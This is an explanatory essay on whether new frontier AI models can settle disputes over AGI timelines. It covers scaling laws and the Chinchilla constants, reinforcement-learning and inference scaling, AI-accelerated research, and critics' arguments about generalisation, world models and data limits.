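# Can evidence settle the AGI timeline debate? What a weak or strong next frontier model would show

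## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Forecasts of when such a system will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, compares several of them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some of the spread comes from how the question is worded (the 2023 survey's median for "full automation of labor" was 2116). But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation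 and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates. Someone might put 10% on AGI by 2030, 50% on AGI by 2045, and 15% on its never arriving. New evidence shifts probability from some years to others but rarely proves a forecaster right or wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about scaling, which means building models with more compute (computing power), more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping broadly the same methods. Some forecasters expect scaling to lead to AGI within years, while others expect it to fall short. Both groups look for evidence in each new frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its day.

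### Building and measuring a frontier model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. Post-training then shapes the model to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in the company's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates the underlying intelligence and later techniques elicit abilities already latent in it. Other researchers think post-training does more than elicit latent abilities.

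Developers can also use compute after training. Inference compute is what a model uses while it answers, for example when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before giving a result. The word "scaling" can therefore refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and people who argue over whether scaling "works" do not always mean the same one. Algorithmic progress is separate from all three and refers to better methods that reach the same performance with less compute.

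Two measures of ability come up constantly. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. A combined score helps because an individual benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the top. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) regard this sort of "benchmark stitching" as a sound basis for extrapolating across models that were tested on different benchmarks.

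The other measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

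### The scaling law and its floor

Pretraining has its own, older yardstick. Loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting text; lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute used. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

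L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the formula, the loss is the sum of three parts. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and it does not shrink. Even an ideal predictor would sometimes be wrong because language is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which word comes after "she opened the".

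The constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. Its values differ from the originals, partly because the original fitting procedure stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed.

| Constant | What it governs | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
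|---|---|---|---|
| E | The floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Size of the model-size penalty | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | Size of the data penalty | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its loss comes to about 1.974. Of that, 1.817 is the floor, E, and scaling can remove only the remaining 0.157. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data take a hundred times the compute. That step cuts the removable part to 0.069, and a second hundredfold step cuts it to 0.030. Each step removes a bit over half of what is left, so the second lowers the loss less than half as much as the first and takes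 a hundred times the compute.

How much room remains thus depends on where the floor lies, which nobody has observed. Researchers infer it from models whose losses are still some way above it. With the original constants, Chinchilla's removable part is 0.227, nearly 50% larger than with the refitted ones. The floor, E, also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. OpenAI reports losses below 0.8 for its recent models, well under both estimates in the table, but it measures them on its own internal code, so they don't contradict those estimates. The lowest achievable loss on that code is also unknown, a weakness OpenAI concedes, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

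The formula also has no term for ability. A fall of 0.03 in loss might improve what a model can do a great deal or very little, and finding out which requires separate tests. For this reason, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Besides measuring loss, Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on a wide range of tasks against Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute, and Chinchilla did better.

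Developers also do not always aim for the lowest loss their budget allows. The refitted formula puts the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for far longer, because it is cheaper to run. A released model may therefore deviate from the curve by design.

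People came to treat new models as tests of scaling because of how OpenAI built the early GPT series. Each release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so the large gain in ability from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looked like the result of scale. By December 2024, that gain had become the standard for judging new models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report that OpenAI's next large model had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

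### Four claims that often run together

When someone says that a new model shows scaling is working, or that it has stopped, they may mean any of four things:

1. More compute still lowers loss.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. Those abilities, with post-training, amount to general intelligence.
4. This happens by a given date.

The claim about loss is the easiest to check, at least for a laboratory with access to its own training curves. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is written as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer's best evidence for the claim is that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But Genewein and colleagues find that scaling laws are highly predictive over a limited range and note cases where simple ones break down, so a good fit up to today's largest model is weaker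 support for predictions several orders of magnitude beyond it.

The claim that lower loss brings new abilities rests on the past record as much as on any law. In OpenAI's account, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those levels of loss. The pattern is real but loose, since someone who knew the next model's loss exactly could not have predicted what it would do.

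Some of the apparent suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests. On ten-step problems marked only right or wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11%, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparent jumps turned into steady improvement once the scoring gave credit for the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They add that this result weakens claims of sudden leaps, but it also fits a picture of steady progress driven by scale.

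The two sides disagree most about the step from better prediction to general intelligence. Patel's Skeptic points out that models already predict the next token better than people do, but that nobody cares about this for its own sake. For the Skeptic, what matters is whether the loss curves track progress towards generality. The Believer answers that good prediction demands understanding, since a model has to grasp evolutionary theory to continue a passage about it well. Both expect the loss curve to fall, so a falling curve cannot decide between them.

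Predicting a date for AGI requires further assumptions, many of them about money and hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times and algorithms become about three times more efficient. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give ten times more "effective compute" each year. They consider each factor uncertain, but think it is harder to forecast how compute translates into ability. A person can accept that scaling would eventually produce AGI and still expect it late because chips, power or funding will run short. Someone else can expect AGI soon, but from a new method rather than from scaling.

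GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows why it helps to separate the claims. It was larger than OpenAI's earlier models and had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o (0.876 against about 0.904). The loss figures come from an analysis by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, which IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news article of December 2026. More scale did lower loss, as far as one comparison can show. GPT-4.5 also scored higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI (137 against 127), so its ability improved somewhat too. But o3, a reasoning model with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, scored 149. Neither the loss nor the score measures whether a model like GPT-4.5, after any amount of post-training, could do nearly all human cognitive work, so a forecaster who thinks scaling leads to AGI and one who thinks it never will can both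 accept these numbers.

### Whether the trajectory continues, and where it points

Sarma and colleagues look for the cruxes of the disagreement, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. They find three: whether scaling present methods is enough for AGI, how fast AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would keep improving after reaching human level. They call the scaling question arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, and they divide it in two. The first part is whether more compute will keep improving capabilities at the largest budgets. The second is whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence or to something impressive that falls short of it.

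The first half combines the claim about loss with the claim about abilities. The loss curve could flatten, or it could keep falling without useful results. Both would count as a plateau, although the causes would be quite different. The question of destination corresponds to the claim about general intelligence.

The review then sorts forecasters into two broad camps, "continuation and sufficiency" and "plateau and insufficiency", but a forecaster can believe in sufficiency and still doubt continuation. In 2023, Patel thought that a model which reached the floor of the scaling law would be smart enough to automate most cognitive labour. But he worried that good training data would run out long before any model got there, unless models could learn from data they generate themselves. He put 70% on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware reaching AGI by 2040. His Skeptic also raises an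 objection that more data would not answer, which is that scaling cannot turn this kind of model into AGI, just as no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon.

Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger form of the doubt that present architectures can reach AGI, which is that they might also be unable to invent the architectures that could. Many short timelines rely on AI systems speeding up AI research, but if this doubt is right, those systems would not supply the missing breakthrough and people would have to find it themselves.

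The review describes itself as a synthesis with no new experiments, and says that language models wrote most of its text under human direction and checking. It is more useful as a guide to the positions than as evidence for one of them. It looks to training runs costing $10 billion or more to settle the dispute. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising at that scale, so the informative results would be on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. Researchers would also need tests that distinguish real generalisation from very good interpolation between training examples, and the review describes designing such tests as a significant unsolved problem.

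## The case that scaling leads to AGI within years

People who expect AGI within years defend two claims about scaling. The bolder claim is that present methods will produce AGI once developers give them enough compute. The more cautious claim is that present methods may lack something, but laboratories will find it through research, using the money, large computers and capable models that scaling also brings.

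In *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew comes close to claiming that scale alone will lead to AGI. If he is right, AGI requires only enlarging and combining existing methods. Pachocki at OpenAI instead relies on scale plus research, as does the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027.

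### From compute to new abilities

The case starts from a long record of AI systems improving with more compute. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's commitment to scaling to about 2017, when several of its projects, including robotics and language modelling, kept improving as they grew. He grants that researchers have found new algorithms since then, but he sees these "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute.

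The next step in the argument is that more compute brings new abilities. New abilities appeared as loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and they have kept appearing. OpenAI now reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics from models with losses below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, though he says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

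The weak point in this argument is the claim that lower loss caused the gains, because post-training, tools and hardware all improved over the same years. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that the jump in mathematics came with a lower loss but doubts that this shows how much the lower loss contributed.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues without relying on loss. He writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that such models will eventually surpass humans. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-6 is hard to dispute. But the argument doesn't include a date, and models could keep improving forever without reaching human level.

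### Reinforcement learning as a second thing to scale

By 2024 pretraining had become harder to scale up, because fresh training data was scarce and larger runs were very expensive. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on its first major reasoning model, o1, responded in Fast Company's *How OpenAI's Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* that "we can scale multiple different things".

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains a model on its own successful attempts, so this method depends much less on new human text. It still depends on pretraining, because if the model never reaches a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce.

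Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also links the two kinds of scaling. He says that when OpenAI improves pretraining, the model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from its own attempts, and all the later steps become easier. If so, gains from the two kinds of scaling multiply. In a 2026 interview reported by R&D World, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and that it was "extremely clear" it would arrive within the next couple of years. He expects its abilities to be uneven, with exceptional performance on some tasks and at least basic competence at almost any intellectual task done on a computer. He is closer than Pachocki to the view that scale alone is enough, since he names no missing discovery. But even he describes OpenAI's latest pretraining run at the time as the result of about two years of research.

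Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Rapid gains in mathematics and programming from this second kind of scaling are therefore weaker evidence about AGI than they look, because those fields have checkable answers and much of what humans do at work doesn't. Pachocki's own idea of AGI favors measurable abilities. According to The Decoder, he told an interviewer that models which do autonomous research and deliver commercial results are closest to what he used to think of as AGI.

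### AI that speeds up AI research

Pachocki calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". His colleague Boaz Barak describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, lower loss means a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas. A lab that gets this loop working can spend compute on finding new methods as well as on training with existing ones.

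Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote a 2023 debate about scaling between a Skeptic and a Believer, now thinks this could happen suddenly. In an argument reported in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. He says both fields contain many overlooked results that a tireless and capable searcher could find. Pachocki draws the same comparison and thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

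The main outside evidence comes from METR. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 they estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A speed-up with another cause supports the claim that scaling plus research will lead to AGI, but gives little support to the claim that scaling alone will.

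Outsiders cannot check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, calling it proprietary. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

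The AI Futures Project nonetheless moved its forecasts much earlier. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Eli Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a milestone much closer to what most people mean by AGI. The forecasts moved this far partly because the group was surprised. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance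 to an acceleration like this one. Zvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is an objection to a runaway process, but AGI could arrive within years without one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of compute. He updates strongly on the first and moderately on the second. Naam's later piece, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is a stronger objection to short timelines. It uses OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task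 that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also relies on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, so his case too depends on research as well as scale. In January 2025 he expected powerful capabilities within two to three years. In September 2026 he wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

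### If AGI needs a new architecture

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that even if language models can never become AGI and the field needs a new paradigm, it doesn't follow that the wait will be long. The need for a new paradigm is a common reason for expecting AGI late.

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long as it already has. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, in 2017, so the median estimate for the next advance of that size is another nine years. In one common form of the rule, if a years have already passed, the chance of waiting more than t further years is a/(a + t). With a = 9, that gives a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so a = 16 for an advance that large,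 and the chance reaches 25% after a little more than five years. He thinks both figures are, if anything, too long, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly.

The formula also leaves a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. So the argument gives good reason not to be sure that AGI is decades away, but it doesn't show that an early date is likely. It also assumes that one such advance would be enough for AGI.

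Alexander then argues that the new method would not have to scale up from scratch. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large computers now exist. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the alternatives they already have, after which scaling would resume where it left off. This is the most speculative part of his case, because a new method might run badly on existing hardware or need years of engineering to match current models. Alexander thinks extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast, whether or not they are the systems that reach AGI.

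Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2026 talk, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks they replaced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, took this as a retreat. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he contrasts it with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that "We now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood".

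The two statements are compatible. Altman could know one way to build AGI and still bet that a better one exists, and in the words Marcus quotes, he doesn't say the new architecture is needed. But his emphasis has changed. Someone who thought present methods were about to deliver AGI would have less reason to send researchers looking for a "mega breakthrough". Altman now sounds as if he holds the scale-plus-research view, whatever he believed in 2025.

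### What would count against it

The view that scale alone is enough leads to the sharper prediction about the next model. If that model uses much more compute than the last one and broadly the same methods, it should be clearly better, including at things the last one did badly. Brockman also expects that by about 2028 models will be good enough, even in their weak spots, for almost any intellectual task on a computer. He didn't say what result before then would count against his view.

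The view that scale plus research will lead to AGI predicts more about a series of models than about the next one. Pachocki expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as recent ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he told reporters that the gains would be considerable in the near future and "extremely significant" in the medium term, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He put no number on either, and *An Alien Mind* names no result that would count against his view. His view could also fit either a fast or a slow fall in loss. Mint's *Explained* reports that he expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach its unknown floor, but each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence.

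Alexander doesn't say what result would count against his view either, but his essay implies one. He allows for a few months of confusion, so a plateau of several years, with laboratories trying one alternative after another, would contradict him.

The AI Futures Project has exposed itself the most to being proved wrong. It publishes dates and probabilities, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measured progress was slower than it had predicted. Their current forecast will look bad if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, unless there has been a deliberate slowdown. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, and if they do, it may never be possible to test the forecast cleanly.

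Critics can fairly complain that "scale plus research" fits any outcome. When pretraining looked weak in 2024, reinforcement learning became another thing to scale. If transformers stall, their successor will count as one more discovery along the path. The claim is also broad enough to include some of its supposed opponents. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* counts OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among those who think scaling is a dead end. Yet Pachocki could largely accept Sutskever's view that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

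Defenders can reply that the turn to reinforcement learning was more than an excuse, because it came with a new prediction that could have failed. Reasoning models might have gained little from the extra training, but o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. The claim can also still be tested. If compute drives discovery, several years of fast-growing budgets should bring large gains, and the decisive ideas should not come mainly from groups with small computers. If better models speed up research, METR's estimate of AI's contribution should rise as models improve. If it fell back towards no speed-up while models kept improving, that would be a serious problem for anyone forecasting 2027.

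## The case that scaling will fall short

Critics of scaling make several arguments. Gary Marcus thinks language models generalise too weakly to be reliable. Others object that the models stop learning when training ends, or that they lack an adequate model of the physical world. Still others argue that the data and reinforcement learning behind recent gains are running out. Any of these arguments could be wrong while the rest are right. For example, a very reliable model might still be unable to learn a new job.

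In a March 2025 survey of 475 specialists from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news column. They were judging the method, not predicting when general intelligence would arrive. Most critics still expect models to keep improving. Transformer's survey of the alternatives concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

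### Weak generalisation

Marcus's essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes neural networks as good at learning but weak at generalisation, and symbolic systems as the reverse. A symbolic system follows explicit rules over variables, as algebra and ordinary computer code do. A multiplication program works on numbers of any length because its rule applies to any x and y. A network that learned multiplication from examples may fail on numbers unlike those it saw. More compute and data help it fit familiar cases more closely, but in Marcus's view they don't give it a general rule. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs, citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

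Tsvi makes a related argument about new ideas in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski. He accepts that models keep succeeding at new tasks but asks why anyone should infer that they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and which people mostly haven't found. Demski partly agrees. He found models useful as an interactive textbook on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. He also found that newer models still made logical errors in proofs, and that the errors had only become harder to spot.

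Those observations are now old, and models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. They have also improved on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games the models have never seen. When the ARC Prize foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. By November it was 81.2%, with the same minimal software around the model. This counts against the idea that language models can only interpolate between training examples. It doesn't show that scale caused the improvement, and a score of 81.2% still falls short of reliability.

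Demski replies more broadly that AI researchers don't need a complete theory of intelligence. They can find a weakness, fix it and look for the next one, and a failed attempt wastes only time. This works well if the gap between models and people consists of many small weaknesses, but if it comes from one deep flaw, researchers could fix the symptoms for years without reaching the cause.

### Learning that stops after training

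Developers freeze a language model's parameters, or weights, once training ends. The model can use what a user gives it, but doing so doesn't change the weights. People keep learning, and they need much less experience to do it. A writer for Transformer passed a driving test after about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving system, which is not a language model and does learn from experience, has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation.

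Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that a large set of skills, each learned slowly, is not general intelligence. On this view, a larger training run gives the model more skills at release but doesn't change how it learns. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has his own research programme, which does not rely on scaling language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks language models won't become AGI, and suspects the human brain needs much less compute than they do.

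Demski doubts that poor data efficiency is permanent in these models. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a person hears while growing up. Transformers reached roughly the level of GPT-2 with changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the data. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so scale alone may reduce the problem. But GPT-2 could do little more than write coherent paragraphs. BabyLM also tests only learning during training, so it doesn't address the problem of frozen weights.

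A simpler reply is that AGI may not need to learn as efficiently as people do. If a developer can train a model once on a million examples of a job and then run thousands of copies, the model can take over the job despite learning slowly. This reply is strong for work that changes little but weaker for science or management, where much of the work involves situations with no close precedent.

### No adequate model of the world

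Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack an understanding of how the physical world behaves. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news article, reports the data comparison behind his argument. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes alone. So a small child has already seen at least as much data as a leading model trains on, and most of what the child saw is not written down anywhere.

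Developers could respond by training on video. LeCun objects that a system that predicts every pixel spends its capacity on unpredictable or unnecessary details. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts the summary instead. A robot using Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move particular objects on command, even though it had not seen them before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to extend this to systems that predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan.

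Comparing bytes is a poor way to compare how much people and models learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a terabyte of visual data may teach much less than a terabyte of text. People born blind also grow up just as intelligent. Transformer also notes that language models have had to build complex representations of language to predict it well. And if AGI means doing the cognitive work that people do on a computer, a model might manage with a poor grasp of physical objects. LeCun's argument matters more for that kind of work if long projects depend on a good model of cause and effect, as some supporters of world models suspect.

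### Limits of data and reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses mostly human text, and Epoch AI's median estimate was that developers would run out of it in 2028. Tsvi further concludes that a system learning from human work might stop improving around human level. Demski replies that two later training methods have already raised this limit. Training on human ratings needs only people who can recognise a better answer, even if they couldn't have written it, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't need people to judge the answers.

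In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, to examine how much compute that second method needs. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain from more training would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute.

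Ord then compared this with pretraining. Two published estimates imply that the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between early GPT models improved performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute would. By the same rule, getting that improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times the compute (1,000 × 1,000).

The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because it began at about 1% of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, he argued, most further gains from compute would come from letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of every answer.

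These estimates are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes come from a few benchmarks. The calculation also assumes that methods stay the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase would take six years. But investment in hardware would have to grow almost 250-fold in those six years, so the reply shows that the increase is conceivable without showing that anyone will pay for it.

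Ord also assumed that pretraining scaling had stalled, but OpenAI has since reported lower pretraining losses and expects them to keep falling. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. This only partly fits Ord's argument, because it suggests that better methods can make up for expensive scaling, at least for a while.

### Whether tools count for the critics or the scalers

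Marcus responds that the systems behind the recent progress are no longer pure language models. Companies now put each model inside a harness, software that gives it tools and memory and checks its work. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness for its programming assistant, Claude Code. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the software carries it out.

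In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus (2026) argues that this makes Claude Code a neurosymbolic system, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI. He considers it the biggest advance since GPT-4 and a "complete vindication" of what he has argued since 2001. He concludes that adding symbolic AI in the right places can achieve much more than scaling alone.

He can point to clear cases. In August 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format every time. Training alone got it to 93% on the company's test, and it reached 100% only when OpenAI added code that blocked any other output. Harnesses also make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tests each model on it twice, once with a minimal harness and once with a harness adapted to the memory features that the model's developer designed.

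| Model | Minimal harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

Software alone therefore added 35 points to Gemini's score. But the best score with the minimal harness rose by about 81 points in eight months, and that improvement came from the models. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model because the model no longer needs them. He said that almost everything left, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks.

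Marcus's claim also depends on a very broad definition of symbolic AI. He told an interviewer that it is really computer programming. By that definition, nearly every AI product is a hybrid, because some program has to run the model. Symbols have a much smaller role in Claude Code than they had in the symbolic AI of the 1980s, which put a specialist's knowledge into rules. In Claude Code, the model supplies the knowledge and the harness manages the work.

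Tool use counts against the claim that a neural network would reach AGI with no other software around it, but not against the view that scale plus research leads to AGI, because a better harness comes from research. The trend over time is the useful evidence. It would strengthen Marcus's case if each new generation needed more hand-written rules to make progress, but Cherny's account suggests that, at least in programming, each needs fewer.

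Marcus doesn't think present hybrids are enough either. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, not a panacea. He reports that one hybrid used almost 100 times less energy than a language model, but it was built for a single purpose, and he wants a general system that can choose the tools each problem needs. According to Infobae, he now calls harness additions "patches" and says the field has to start from scratch. He can consistently hold that companies chose the right ingredient but used it badly. But then a harness's failure wouldn't count against his view, even though its success would support it.

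### What the critics predict

Few critics have said what they expect from the next model in particular. Their arguments still imply something about it:

| Argument | Results that fit it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generalisation | Higher scores, with strange failures on unfamiliar problems | Very few errors on unfamiliar problems, without rules written for them |
| No learning after training | More skills on the day of release | A model that learns a new job from about as much experience as a person needs, and remembers it |
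| No model of the world | Better writing, code and mathematics | A language model that plans reliably in unfamiliar physical settings |
| Limits of reinforcement learning | Gains that depend on longer reasoning | Large gains from more of the same training, with no more inference compute |

An ordinary improvement in benchmark scores fits every row, so it refutes none of these critics. Ord's argument is the easiest to test on a normal release because it is about where the gains come from. But the developer would have to reveal how much reinforcement learning it used, and developers rarely do.

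Some critics have predicted specific failures that anyone can check. In October 2025 Bouchard thought language models were sure to fail at a video game they had never seen. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are now strong evidence against that, though its games are simpler than most commercial ones. LeCun said in 2024 that his own research programme would need at least a decade, and probably much more, to reach human-level AI. If language models reached it before 2034, he would have been wrong about both the method and how long it would take.

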